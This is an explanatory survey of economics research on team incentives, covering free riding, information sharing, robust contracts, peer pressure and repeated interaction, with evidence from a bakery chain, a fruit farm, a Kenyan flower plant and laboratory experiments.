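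Hidden ability can also change who should work with whom. Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez (2021), in *The Optimal Assortativity of Teams Inside the Firm*, modelled a firm that should group productive workers together if only productivity or only effort is hidden. When both are hidden and workers add little to one another's productivity, mixed teams may be better, and the manager may then prefer to let workers choose their own teams.

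### Sharing the cost of acting on information

Doctors who treat a patient together have to pool what they know before deciding who should do what. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) models such a team working together indefinitely. In each period, members report what they know and then choose their efforts. They can see one another's efforts, but a court can see only the output.

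Suppose Anna can recommend a test that would cost Ben 40 to carry out. Only Anna knows whether it would add 100 or 20 to the output, which they share equally. Without further payments, she would recommend it even if it added only 20, because she would gain 10 and bear none of the cost. Ben would expect this and might ignore her advice.

The remedy is for each member to pay the same share of everyone's effort costs as they receive of the output. Anna then pays 20 towards the test. If it adds 100, each of them gains 30, and if it adds 20, each loses 10. Both therefore want the test only when it is worth its cost. Garicano and colleagues proved that when the private information concerns productivity, every simple arrangement that is fully efficient in their model must share the surplus this way.

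A court can't enforce the payment for effort, so Anna will keep her promise to pay only if she values the future of the partnership more than the 20 she would save by breaking it. This need for trust affects who should own the team. If Anna and Ben always work hard at the same time, the payments they owe each other largely cancel out, so a partnership requires little trust. If members are needed at different times, it is better for one person to own everything and pay the rest. Garicano and colleagues compare a band, whose members are all essential, with a star who hires backing musicians.

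They also point to Spanish fishing crews, who deduct shared expenses and a small wage from the value of the catch before dividing the rest between the shipowner and the crew. This arrangement resembles the one in the model, but the crews may not have adopted it to encourage honest reports.

The arrangement fails when members have private information about their own effort costs. Suppose Ben's test adds 100 and costs him 40, but he says it costs 60. He and Anna still carry out the test, but she pays him 30 instead of 20. For Ben to report honestly, he has to receive the whole surplus plus an amount that his report can't change, and the same is true of every other member. When the benefit of one member's low cost depends on everybody else's costs, no scheme with a balanced budget can pay every member this way, even if members see one another work. This result, from Garicano and colleagues,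 requires honesty to be best whatever the others' costs turn out to be, so it doesn't contradict d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's.

This result is unwelcome for a designer worried about hidden goals. A private aim acts like a cost of effort, so team members can share what they know about the project more easily than what they would rather be doing.

### When the designer does not know what members can do

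So far, the designer has known which actions members can take. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study a designer who knows only some of these actions, while the members know all of them. The designer judges each contract by its worst result over all the actions members might have. Dai and Toikka assume that members care only about average pay and can't pay fines.

A 2017 draft by Dai and Toikka shows how a tournament can fail. Suppose a bonus of 100 goes to whichever of two salespeople sells more, and they split it if they tie. The employer knows that each can sell at a cost of 20, but not that each can also claim credit for the other's sales at no cost. A salesperson who is the only one to do this wins the bonus, but if both do it, neither sells anything.

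| | Colleague sells | Colleague claims credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay minus cost from selling** | 30 | −20 |
| **Pay from claiming credit** | 100 | 50 |

Claiming credit is better whatever the colleague does, so the employer pays 100 for no sales. Dai and Toikka found that a similar problem can arise under any contract that lets two members disagree about which results are better. To do well in the worst case, a contract must make members' pay rise and fall together in fixed proportions. If the budget must also balance, each member should receive a fixed share of the output.

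Fixed shares don't cure free riding, but they do provide a guarantee that one can calculate. Suppose the designer knows that Anna and Ben can produce 200 if Anna makes an effort that costs her 10 and Ben makes one that costs him 40, and that either can do nothing at no cost. With shares α and β, they have an equilibrium that maximises

output − (Anna's cost)/α − (Ben's cost)/β.

As with private benefits, a cost counts for more when the member's share is smaller. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs, which gives Anna a third and Ben two thirds. For the actions the designer knows about, the expression is then 200 − 30 − 60 = 110. If the members choose other actions in that equilibrium, the expression must be at least 110 for those actions too. The true surplus is never smaller than the expression, so the team is sure of at least 110, compared with 150 if both do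 the work the designer has in mind.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the team grows. With ten members whose work costs 10 each, the known output has to exceed 1,000 before fixed shares guarantee any surplus, although the work costs only 100 in total. The calculation also assumes that members settle on the best equilibrium and that no unknown action is more attractive to them than the least costly one the designer knows. The guarantee would fail if a member had a private aim, unknown to the designer, that they would rather pursue than rest.

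Judging contracts by the worst case may also be too cautious, since a manager can often rule out some actions as implausible. For instance, the manager might know that members' work doesn't interact. In the earlier example, a manufacturer could pay two such retailers separately without losing anything, provided that the same luck didn't affect them both. But Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, found that if the manager doesn't know all the actions members could take, the contracts that do best in the worst case must link their pay. If the members are alike and each either succeeds or fails, each should earn more when the other succeeds.

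*Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for workers who make one another more productive. In its model, a firm can measure both individual and team performance, and it typically pays some workers only for their own results, even though this ignores useful information. The firm knows what its workers can do, but a team bonus is worth less to workers who doubt that their colleagues will make an effort.

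## How members reward and punish one another

Most of the schemes described so far rely on a contract to punish lapses. Colleagues may be better placed to do it, because they can see who came in late and whose work needed redoing. A team reward also gives them a reason to do it. If Ben's pay depends only on his own results, Anna's idleness costs him nothing, but if they share the output equally, he loses half of whatever she fails to produce. A team reward can therefore work better than the one-shot theory predicts.

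### Peer pressure

Kandel and Lazear, in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), added pressure from colleagues to the standard model. A member with an equal share of the output, x, chooses effort e to maximise

x/n − C(e) − P(e),

where C is the cost of effort and P is the discomfort that comes from colleagues or from the member's own conscience. Pressure raises effort if P falls as e rises, so that working a little harder brings some relief. Disapproval that no amount of extra work would reduce only makes people miserable.

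In the equal-shares example, suppose members feel discomfort of 50 for each unit by which their effort falls short of a norm of 1. Two members would otherwise each make an effort of 1/2. With the norm, a further unit of effort brings each member 50 in pay and reduces their discomfort by 50, so both make the efficient effort of 1. They feel no discomfort, because they meet the norm, and each finishes with 50. If the norm were 1.25, they would still make an effort of 1, but each would feel 12.5 of discomfort and finish with 37.5, the same as without any pressure. A norm above 1.25 would leave them worse off than free riding does. An employer would bear part of this burden too, because, as Barron and Gjerde (1997) point out in *Peer pressure in an agency relationship*, it must compensate workers both for the discomfort and for the effort of watching one another.

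Somebody also has to apply the pressure. Suppose a reprimand would get a colleague to raise their effort from 1/2 to 1, and that the awkwardness of giving it is as bad as losing 10 in pay. The extra work adds 50 to output and is as bad for the colleague as losing 37.5, so the reprimand leaves the team slightly better off overall. In a team of two, whoever gives it gains 25 in pay. In a team of ten they gain only 5, which doesn't make up for the awkwardness, so everyone waits for someone else to speak up, creating a second free-rider problem. Guilt avoids this problem because it needs no enforcer, but an employer can't easily produce it.

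### Working together repeatedly

Carpenter, Bowles and Gintis (2006) note that most explanations of why members monitor one another rely on small groups or repeated interaction. Repetition helps because members can punish one another by no longer working hard themselves, which takes no courage.

Suppose the two members in the equal-shares example see each other's effort. Both make an effort of 1 until somebody cuts back, and after that both make an effort of 1/2 for good. A member who cuts back to 1/2 gets 62.5 instead of 50 once, and then 37.5 instead of 50 in every later period. Let δ be the weight a member gives to the next period compared with this one, which may reflect impatience or the chance that the team will break up. Efficient effort is an equilibrium if

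12.5 ≤ 12.5 · δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. In a team of ten the gain and the later losses are both 40.5, so the answer is the same.

The members share the whole output in every period, yet they work efficiently. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which applies when members choose their efforts only once and can't respond to what a colleague did. Efficient work in the large team requires everyone to see what everyone else is doing, which is much less likely with ten people than with two. Making the low effort in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the members are.

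Even a relationship with a known end can help. Arya, Fellingham and Glover (1997), in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, showed that an employer who sees only the group's performance can pay smaller bonuses when the team repeats its task. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, gives an example with two periods. Scaled up so that working costs 10, a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both members work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. In a single period each member needs a bonus of 25 for success. Over two periods, the employer can offer 20 in the first and 25 in the second:

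| Average pay minus cost | First period, bonus of 20 | Second period, bonus of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member, if both work | 6 | 10 |
| A member who shirks while the other works | 8 | 10 |
| Each member, if both shirk | 6 | 7.5 |

With the larger bonus, there are two equilibria, one in which both members work and one in which both shirk. Winter's employer spent money to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody works, but here it is useful because the members can switch to it in the second period to punish shirking in the first. Anna gains 2 by shirking in the first period but loses 2.5 if Ben responds by shirking in the second. The employer pays each of them 36 on average over the two periods instead of 40.

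The weak point is that Ben also loses 2.5. Once Anna has shirked, both would do better to ignore it and work. Glover acknowledges the objection but thinks real people may well behave differently after a colleague has let them down.

### Why joint rewards make the threat stronger

Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, studied workers who work together with no fixed end date, and found a reason to pay them jointly even when the employer can measure each one's results. Suppose two workers have separate tasks and, as in earlier examples, each succeeds with probability 0.8 by working, at a cost of 10, and 0.6 by shirking. An individual bonus for success would have to be 50 to make working worthwhile, and since it is paid with probability 0.8, it would average 40. Under this bonus, neither worker can reward or punish the other by working or shirking, because neither's effort affects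 the other's pay.

Now suppose the employer pays a bonus only if both succeed. Kvaløy and Olsen (2005), in *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts*, restate Che and Yoo's formula for the smallest bonus that works,

c / [(q + δp)(q − p)],

where c is the cost of working, q the chance of success with work and p the chance without it. If δ is 0.75, the bonus is 40, and the average payment to each worker falls to 25.6. The alternative of rewarding a worker who succeeds while the other fails takes a bonus of 250, which again costs 40 on average.

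| Average pay minus cost | Each, if both work | A worker who shirks alone | Each, if both shirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 40 if both succeed | 15.6 | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| Bonus of 250 for succeeding alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Under the joint bonus, a worker who shirks gains 3.6 once, then loses 1.2 in every later period because the other retaliates by shirking too. At this level of patience, that loss is just enough to deter them. Under the competitive bonus, the same retaliation would help the worker it was meant to punish, because a worker is more likely to win when their rival stops trying. The two would also both be better off under this bonus if they agreed to shirk.

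The same threat lets an employer keep more of a joint product. *Incentive Contracts for Teams* (Landeo and Spier, 2015) gives an example in which two members produce 344 if both work, 200 if one does and 100 if neither does, and working costs each of them 38. With only one round, each member needs about 26 per cent of the output for both working to be an equilibrium. If there is always a three in four chance of another round, 17 per cent is enough, and the employer's share rises from 162 to about 225.

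Joint pay can become more expensive than comparing the workers when they share luck, because the employer then pays bonuses for success that effort did not cause. In Glover's two-period example, again scaled so that effort costs 10, workers succeed with probability 0.9 if they work and 0.8 if they shirk, unless shared luck makes both succeed regardless. Paying workers by comparing their results costs the employer 180 per worker over the two periods. Joint pay with mutual monitoring costs 156 if the chance of shared luck is one in ten, but 208 if it is three in ten.

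### When the bonus is only a promise

An employer can often judge a team's work without being able to prove its quality in court. The bonus then depends on the employer's wish to be trusted in future. Kvaløy and Olsen (2019), in *Relational Contracts, Multiple Agents, and Correlated Outputs*, studied such promises when the employer sees only total output. If the employer breaks a promise to one member, all of them stop cooperating. The largest bonus that members will believe in is therefore

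δ/(1 − δ) · (surplus per member in each period).

The best contract pays everyone this bonus if output exceeds a target, and nothing extra otherwise. When luck follows a normal distribution, the target equals the team's expected output, so the team exceeds it half the time.

Suppose the members in the equal-shares example each have luck with a standard deviation of 100, and δ is 0.9. Efficient effort gives a surplus of 50 each, so members will believe in a bonus of up to 450. The bonus they need depends on the number of members and on how their luck is correlated:

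| Members | Correlation of 0.2 | Unrelated luck | Correlation of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 388 | 354 | 317 |
| 3 | 514 | 434 | 336 |
| 4 | 634 | 501 | 317 |
| 5 | 752 | 560 | 251 |

When members' luck is unrelated, a team of three can work efficiently but a team of four can't. Total output varies more as the team grows, so each person's effort makes less difference to whether the team reaches its target. This happens even though members of a larger team don't have to split a fixed bonus more ways. If one member tends to do well when another does badly, as with partners who serve different industries, their luck cancels out and a large team can be better than a small one. Members in this model don't mind risk, but they benefit from steadier output because it makes their own effort matter more to the result.

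Free riding can even make the employer's promise more believable. In Kvaløy and Olsen's *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (2013), members can bargain over what they have produced if the arrangement breaks down. After a breakdown, a large team would free ride so much that it would produce little. Both sides therefore have more to lose from a breakdown, so the employer can credibly promise a larger bonus.

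If the employer can observe individual results, a single bonus for the best performer is easier to promise than a bonus for everyone. But competition removes the threat that colleagues hold over one another. In their earlier paper, Kvaløy and Olsen weigh these two effects and predict that employers will use relative pay more where effort is very productive, because employers there have more to lose by breaking their word and can employ less patient workers on such terms.

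### Similar members can take turns

Members can also use their ability to watch and punish one another to enforce agreements that the employer would dislike. Suppose the project in Glover's two-period example succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4 when only one member works, because either can do most of the job. With a bonus of 20, each member gets 6 when both work. If they take turns working, each gets 4 when working and 14 when not, an average of 9. Very patient members will take turns, and the employer must raise the bonus to 50 to stop them. With the original probability of 0.4, taking turns would bring them only 3 on average, so a bonus of 20 is enough.

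Glover and Kim (2020), in *Optimal Team Composition*, apply this to choosing team members. A team is specialised if its members can do each other's work, like two theorists writing a theoretical paper, and mixed if they need each other's work, like a theorist and an empiricist writing a paper with both kinds of analysis. In mixed teams, the pay needed to keep everyone working falls steadily as the members expect to stay together longer. In specialised teams, it falls at first but rises once the members are patient enough to take turns working. An employer may therefore prefer a mixed team even if two specialists would produce more when both work.

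This is in tension with Kandel and Lazear's argument that partners often share an occupation because pressure works better among people who understand one another's jobs. Which members can observe each other may also matter more in mixed teams. Li and Xiong, in *Incentives in Networked Teams*, found that who observes whom makes no difference when members' efforts are substitutes.

The members of Glover and Kim's mixed teams have different skills, but they all find work equally burdensome and none has a favourite project. Their result therefore supports pairing a theorist with an empiricist, but not pairing two people who want to write different papers.

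### When members have private aims

Repeated interaction can keep a team working together when no balanced rule could do so in a single period. Suppose Anna and Ben again share the output equally and have private aims worth 60 each. Each gets 100 per period if both work on the project and 60 if both leave. A member who leaves alone gets 110 in that period, then 60 in every later period if the other leaves too. Leaving therefore gains that member 10 once and loses 40 in each later period, so both stay if the discount factor δ is at least 0.2.

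A difference in their aims weakens the threat. If Anna's aim is worth only 30, she would rather go on working alone for 50 than stop, and Ben knows it, so she can't credibly threaten to leave for good. A one-period strike, after which both return to the project, might work. It deters Ben if δ is at least 0.25, and Anna will go through with it if δ is at least about 0.29, provided Ben comes back only after she has struck. The member who cares least about doing something else, and whom the team can most rely on, therefore finds it hardest to punish others.

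Colleagues also have no reason to punish a lapse if they gain more from it than they lose in pay, so the designer cannot rely on peer pressure to prevent it. Suppose ten members divide half of their output equally and the employer keeps the rest. One member pursues a private aim by rewriting working software in a more elegant style. The rewrite is worth 30 to that member and 6 to each of the nine colleagues, who like using it, but it reduces output by 100. It is wasteful because the benefits total only 84. Each colleague, however, loses only 5 in pay and gains 6, so they will cover for the member. If the members divided the whole output, each colleague would lose 10 and would object.

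Team members can also put pressure on colleagues who work too hard. Suppose two members, Anna and Ben, each earn a bonus of 100 for producing 200, and they expect the employer to raise the target to 220 if they ever exceed it. Each would then need an effort of 1.1 to earn the same bonus, at a cost of 60.5 instead of 50. If Ben enjoys the work and wants to do more, Anna has good reason to stop him. The discomfort P in Kandel and Lazear's model now rises with effort, so it lowers output. Close friendships and good mutual monitoring make the restriction easier to enforce. *Peer Pressure and Job Market Signaling* examines a similar conflict in education, where people may lose their peers' approval if they invest in skills to impress employers.

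### Making one member responsible

Under Holmström's group bonus, everyone loses the bonus when the team fails. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, instead consider a manager who won't punish anyone who may be blameless. The project needs work from at least two members, and any member could take charge and ask the others for help. If the project fails, the manager can't tell who should have stepped forward, so nobody is punished. The members foresee this, and nobody takes charge, although they would have had no trouble coordinating.

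The manager can solve the problem by naming one member as responsible, but this has no effect unless the rules protect all the others from blame. With that protection, the named member knows that a failure will count against them, so they start work and ask for help. Naming someone is unnecessary when only one member has enough influence to get the others to work, since the manager already knows whom to hold responsible.

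The others help because refusing a colleague is uncomfortable, and in the model the discomfort grows with how much that colleague has contributed. This is peer pressure again, and it may be weak among members who think the team has chosen the wrong project. Their leader could then get very little help and still take all the blame.

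## What workplace studies found

*Team Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2012) cites a 1995 survey of large American companies in which 70 per cent used some kind of team reward, but reports finding little field evidence on the effects. A field study can't measure how much people dislike their work, so it can't show how far a team falls short of efficient effort. It can, however, compare a team reward with a salary, individual pay or another team reward.

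### A sales bonus for bakery staff

In 2014 a German bakery chain was under pressure from discount supermarkets that had begun to sell freshly baked bread. Its sales staff earned 9 to 11 euros an hour, however much their shop sold. Some managers had considered a team bonus but expected free riding to make it useless. For *Team Incentives and Performance* (2015), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues persuaded the firm to test one. They paired shops with similar predicted sales and randomly chose one shop in each pair to get the bonus. From April to June, 97 shops had the bonus and 96 did not.

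A shop that reached its monthly sales target received 100 euros for its staff to share in proportion to their hours. The bonus rose by 50 euros for each percentage point above the target, up to a limit of 300 euros. The average shop had monthly sales of about 27,000 euros and seven employees, about five of them eligible for the bonus. An extra percentage point therefore meant about 270 euros in sales for the shop but paid each eligible employee only about 10 euros, or less than 4 cents per euro of sales.

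When one firm introduced a team bonus in some of its shops, sales there rose by about 3 per cent and wages by 2.3 per cent on average. Each dollar of bonus brought the firm $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in operating profit. The firm then extended the bonus to all its shops, and over the next six months sales in the two groups of shops converged.

This team reward clearly worked better than fixed pay. The result fits the equal-shares example, in which members work harder for even a small share of the output than for a salary. But it doesn't show that the staff came close to efficient effort. Many shops went past the point at which the bonus stopped rising, so staff may have had considerable room to work harder.

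Customer numbers rose about as much as sales, which suggests that staff served more people rather than selling more to each. The effect was larger in areas with high property prices. Friebel and colleagues think this is because office workers there tend to arrive all at once and are less willing to wait. Staff can shorten the queue by helping a colleague at the counter or by making sandwiches in a quiet hour for the next shift. Individual rewards can discourage this kind of help, as with Itoh's salespeople. The chain couldn't have paid individual bonuses, because it measured only what each shop sold.

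Larger shops responded to the bonus at least as strongly as small ones, although each person's share was smaller. This goes against the simple prediction that effort falls in proportion to team size, but it could happen if one person's effort makes a colleague's more productive. Shops with a poor sales record also responded more, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

### Colleagues who could not earn the bonus

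About 30 per cent of the bakery's staff held "mini-jobs", which in Germany were tax-free up to 450 euros a month. Anyone who earned more had to pay tax on the whole amount. The firm excluded mini-job workers from the bonus because it could have left them worse off. As a result, only some of the staff in a shop gained from higher sales.

The bonus had much less effect in shops where a larger proportion of workers were excluded from it, and above a certain proportion it had none. Eligible workers had good reason to urge their colleagues on, as the theory of peer pressure supposes, but they seem to have had little success. The final version of the study, *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017), concludes that peer pressure did little to overcome free riding.

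This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus was assigned to shops at random, but the number of mini-jobbers in each shop was not. Shops that rely on mini-jobbers may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are or how well their staff know one another. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about giving a team reward to only part of a team.

The researchers found no change in staff turnover or job satisfaction during the three-month trial, but a longer trial might have shown one.

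### Bonuses for solving unfamiliar problems

Unlike a team doing routine work, a team with an unfamiliar problem has to work out who should do what, and members who enjoy the problem may not need a bonus. *The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of field experiments on such work with more than 5,000 participants. Bonuses improved performance even among teams with strong motivation of their own. This is evidence against the worry that paying motivated people discourages them, at least for a short task.

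The bonuses also made teams keener to have a leader. That could matter as much as any extra effort, since a leader can give each part of the job to whoever does it best. *The effects of incentives in non-routine analytical team tasks* (Englmaier, 2022) is the preregistration of a further experiment, which offers teams a bonus for finishing within 45 minutes. The experiment was designed to test whether the bonus changes how teams match people to tasks and whether members share what they know.

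Participants in such experiments are trying to finish the same task. A bonus for finishing gives them a reason to organise themselves, but it would be less useful if half the team wanted to work on something else.

### Fruit pickers who chose their own teams

The bakery's head office assigned staff to shops. Where people can choose their colleagues, a reward may also change who works with whom, and Bandiera and colleagues found that this change can reverse the reward's effect.

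The experiment took place in 2005 on a British fruit farm whose pickers came from Eastern Europe for the season. They worked in teams of five, each picking a separate row of plants, and split the team's piece-rate earnings equally. One person's picking didn't help or hinder another's, so this was close to the equal-shares example with five members. Each week the pickers chose their teams for the next, and a team could form only if all five agreed.

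A picker could look for fast teammates, who would raise the whole team's pay, or for friends. Friends were good company, and pickers were less inclined to free ride on them. An earlier study on the same farm had found that pickers took account of how their effort affected their friends.

For the first eight weeks, teams earned only the piece rate, which continued throughout. On 4 August the farm began posting a daily chart of how much each team had picked. On 2 September it added a weekly cash prize for the most productive team at each site and for each type of fruit.

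| Added to the team piece rate | Change in average productivity | Teams affected | Teams that kept the same members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rankings | 14% lower than with the piece rate alone | Only the less productive ones | No change |
| A weekly prize as well | 24% higher than with rankings | Only the more productive ones | 25% higher |

Together, the two changes raised productivity to about 7 per cent above its original level. But the rankings alone, which cost the farm almost nothing, lowered it.

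Under both schemes, pickers left their friends and joined people of similar ability. Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a model of teams of two. A worker with ability θ who makes effort e picks θe, and the effort costs them e²/2. The workers share the proceeds equally. If they are friends, each also enjoys the other's company and gives some weight, π, to the other's earnings. Each then chooses

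e = p(1 + π)θ/2,

where p is the strength of the incentive, including any pride in a high ranking. Among strangers π is zero, so they work less for the same incentive.

Suppose that two fast pickers (θ = 2) each have a slow friend (θ = 1). Each person values a dollar for their friend at 25 cents and the friend's company at 0.5.

| Strength of incentive, p | Who works together | Output of the two teams | Total |
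|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Friends | 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 1.3 | Fast with fast, slow with slow | 5.2 and 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 1.6 | Fast with fast, slow with slow | 6.4 and 1.6 | 8 |

At an incentive strength of 1.2, a fast picker is slightly better off staying with a friend. At 1.3, a fast teammate is worth more than the friend's company, so the fast pickers team up and the slow ones are left to work with each other. Output falls despite the stronger incentive because nobody is working for a friend's sake any more. It recovers only if the incentive rises by more than a quarter, from 1.2 to above 1.5, which makes up for the lost goodwill. The farm's rankings seem to have acted like the small increase and its prize like the large one.

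Teams that kept the same members picked no less under the rankings, so the average probably fell because other teams had regrouped. However, teams that chose to stay together may not have been typical. In a survey, fewer pickers said they pushed their teammates or gave them instructions during the prize period than when they were paid only the piece rate.

The prize helped the fast teams, since it went only to the best and slow teams had no realistic chance of winning it. The bakery bonus instead helped weak shops, which only had to beat a target based on their own past sales.

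Regrouping by ability has another drawback, which the fruit farm study couldn't show because the pickers worked separately. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2012), in *Diversity and Productivity in Production Teams*, found that teams at a garment plant produced more when their members differed more in ability. If fast workers there had formed teams without the slow ones, the plant might have produced less, even with no loss of goodwill.

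The farm experiment compares different parts of one season, because pickers could see one another and would have noticed if their neighbours had different terms. Productivity had not shifted on the same dates in the previous three years, so the weather or ripening fruit is unlikely to explain the results. The experiment shows that strengthening a team reward can reduce output, but not that the pickers would have done better without one, because it did not test individual pay or a salary.

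### Rival groups at a flower plant

On the farm, friendship brought some members' goals closer together. The best evidence on members whose goals conflict comes from the Kenyan flower packers mentioned earlier. *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms* (Hjort, 2014) used a packing plant's daily output records for 924 workers in 2007 and 2008.

Workers packed roses in teams of three. A supplier threw out poor flowers, sorted the rest and placed them on the tables of two processors, who removed the leaves, trimmed the stems and made up the bunches. In 2007 the supplier earned a team reward, a piece rate of w for every rose the team finished. Each processor earned individual pay of 2w for every rose she finished.

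The workers came in nearly equal numbers from two rival political blocs, one led by the Kikuyu and the other by the Luo. They took leave at irregular times, and when they returned they filled vacant places in the order they arrived that morning. In effect, chance decided who worked with whom. In 2007, 25.6 per cent of teams were entirely from one bloc, compared with the 25.5 per cent expected under random assignment. Hjort could therefore compare the same people working with different teammates, across more than 28,000 distinct teams.

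| Difference in output from teams of a single bloc | 2007 | Early 2008, during political violence | Rest of 2008, with processors on team pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor from the supplier's rival bloc | −5% | −9% | −5% |
| Both processors from the supplier's rival bloc | −8% | −16% | −16% |

In 2007, suppliers passed on fewer roses when both processors on their team came from the rival bloc, even though this also cut the suppliers' own piece-rate earnings. When a team had one processor from each bloc, suppliers favoured the one from their own. That processor produced 7 per cent more than processors in single-bloc teams, while the other produced 18 per cent less.

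The team reward tied the supplier's pay to every rose, but it also meant that working harder earned money for a rival. Unlike Anna in the earlier example, who left the project when she disliked Ben's earnings enough, the suppliers stayed at their tables and worked more slowly.

These are losses of output, and Hjort's data can't show whether the workers themselves were worse off in mixed teams.

### How Hjort inferred what suppliers wanted

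None of these figures comes from asking suppliers how they felt about their colleagues. People from different groups might also produce less because they find it harder to talk to one another or are used to different ways of working. Hjort could distinguish between these explanations in several ways.

When one worker replaced another of similar productivity, output didn't change if both belonged to the same bloc. If the newcomer made a single-bloc team mixed, output fell by 5 or 8 per cent, depending on the kind of mixture. Almost all of the fall came on the first day, and output then stayed at the lower level for as long as the team lasted, which isn't the pattern gradual learning would have produced.

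Political alliances between tribes affected the output of mixed teams, but common ancestry apparently did not. The Luo and the Luhya have different origins but were political allies in 2007, and teams that mixed them were about as productive as teams drawn from one tribe. The Luhya and the Kikuyu are both Bantu peoples but were on opposite sides, and teams that mixed them lost about as much output as teams of Luo and Kikuyu.

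At the end of December 2007, a disputed presidential election set off violence between the two blocs that killed more than 1,200 people. The plant kept working, and its employees, who lived on the farm, were absent no more than usual. Their skills and languages had not changed, but output dropped by a further 7 per cent in teams where both processors came from the bloc opposed to the supplier's. In teams with one processor from each bloc, the processor from the rival bloc produced much less and the one from the supplier's own bloc slightly more. Nine months after the conflict ended, there was no sign that attitudes had recovered.

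Such tests are necessary because a gap in output between uniform and mixed teams doesn't prove that members dislike one another. At the garment plant, teams made up entirely of Hispanic workers also produced more than ethnically mixed teams with the same mix of abilities. But mixed teams were no more likely to break up when pay was the same, and Hamilton and colleagues found little evidence that workers wanted to be apart.

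Bandiera and colleagues asked pickers to name up to seven friends, which measures how people feel about their colleagues more directly than output does. Neither that study nor Hjort's measured private aims or examined disagreement about what to produce. The pickers' only task was to pick fruit. Workers at the flower plant packed only roses, and their conflict was about who should benefit from the work.

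### What changed when the processors shared their pay

On 11 February 2008, six weeks into the violence, the plant switched the processors to team pay, so each earned w for every rose their team finished. The supplier's terms stayed the same. The plant still paid a total of 3w per rose, so the change affected only how pay was divided among the processors.

To see how this affected a hostile supplier, suppose she counts a shilling for a member of her own bloc as 20 cents in her own pocket and minds a shilling for a rival as much as losing 20 cents. Each finished rose is then worth the following to her, including her own pay:

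| Team and destination of the rose | Processors on individual pay | Processors on team pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies, rose sent to either | 1.4w | 1.4w |
| One ally and one rival, rose sent to the ally | 1.4w | w |
| One ally and one rival, rose sent to the rival | 0.6w | w |
| Two rivals, rose sent to either | 0.6w | 0.6w |

A supplier with one ally and one rival can no longer favour either of them, because both processors earn the same from each rose. In Hjort's model, supplying them evenly also raises output, because extra roses add less to the output of a processor who already has plenty. A supplier with two rivals is in the same position as before, because every rose still benefits people she dislikes and the new rule only spreads that benefit between them.

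In teams with one processor from each bloc, a 30 per cent gap between the two processors' output disappeared, and total output rose by 4 per cent. Output in teams with two rival processors stayed 16 per cent below that of single-bloc teams.

Team pay should also have encouraged the processors to free ride, since each now earned only half as much for a rose she finished herself. But in the teams where favouritism between processors had not been a problem, output fell by only about 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Hjort suggests this was because the processors could easily watch each other. About half of all teams had one processor from each bloc, so the plant's total output went up.

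This team reward worked better than individual pay because it broke the link between a processor's pay and her own output. Breaking that link is usually the main weakness of a team reward, but here the link had given a hostile colleague a way to hurt her. Ray and Weretka's advice to pay rivals for outdoing each other would have been dangerous at this plant, where suppliers could decide how many roses a rival received.

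The change applied to the whole plant at once, so no group remained on individual pay for comparison. The supervisors said nothing else changed at the same time. Some teams recovered during 2008, but the teams with two rival processors did not. Calmer politics should have helped those teams too, so it is unlikely to explain the recovery.

Alternatively, processors may have changed the suppliers' behaviour. Once they shared their pay, a processor gained from her colleague's roses as well as her own, so she might have pressed a supplier from her own bloc to treat both fairly. Hjort accepts that such pressure may have played some part, but doubts that it could also explain the drop in output during the violence.

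Hjort estimates that teaming workers only with members of their own bloc would have raised output by about 4 per cent before the violence, 8 per cent during it and 6 per cent after the move to team pay. During 2007 the managers appear not to have noticed the differences between teams. They kept the teams mixed even after the violence made the losses much larger, and may have done so because they feared that separating workers would worsen relations in the quarters where the workers all lived.

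## What laboratory experiments found, with people and with language models

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost of effort, which the workplace studies could not measure. Participants usually choose a number that stands for effort instead of doing real work, and higher numbers cost them more. The experimenter can work out the efficient choice and the equilibrium beforehand, then compare them with what participants choose.

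### Equal sharing in groups of six

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, ran experiments on group incentives with 408 students at New York University. Most of the students worked in anonymous groups of six. Each student chose a number, e, from 0 to 100, and gave up e²/100 points for it. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus a random amount between −40 and 40, and each unit of output earned the group 1.5 points. After each round, students saw the group's output but not one another's choices.

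The efficient level of effort is 75. When six people share equally, each earns only 0.25 points from an extra unit of their own effort, so each person's best choice is 12.5, a sixth of the efficient level, whatever the others do.

Students chose 34.86 on average in the first round and 18.63 in the twenty-fifth, so the theory's prediction was much too pessimistic at first but more accurate by the end. If everyone had chosen the final average, the surplus would have been 44 per cent of the maximum, compared with 31 per cent in the predicted equilibrium.

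### Targets, competition and inspections

The same study tested several alternatives to equal sharing:

| Scheme | Predicted effort | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12.5 | Average fell from 35 to 19 |
| Equal shares if output reaches 450, otherwise about 1 point each | 75 | Effort dropped sharply after repeated misses |
| Two teams compete, and the loser pays the winner 360 points | 75 | Highest average output of the group schemes, but short of the efficient level |
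| Individual pay with a 70 per cent chance of inspection | 75 | Median of about 75 |
| Individual pay with a 30 per cent chance of inspection | 0 | Median near zero if frequent inspections came first, sometimes higher otherwise |

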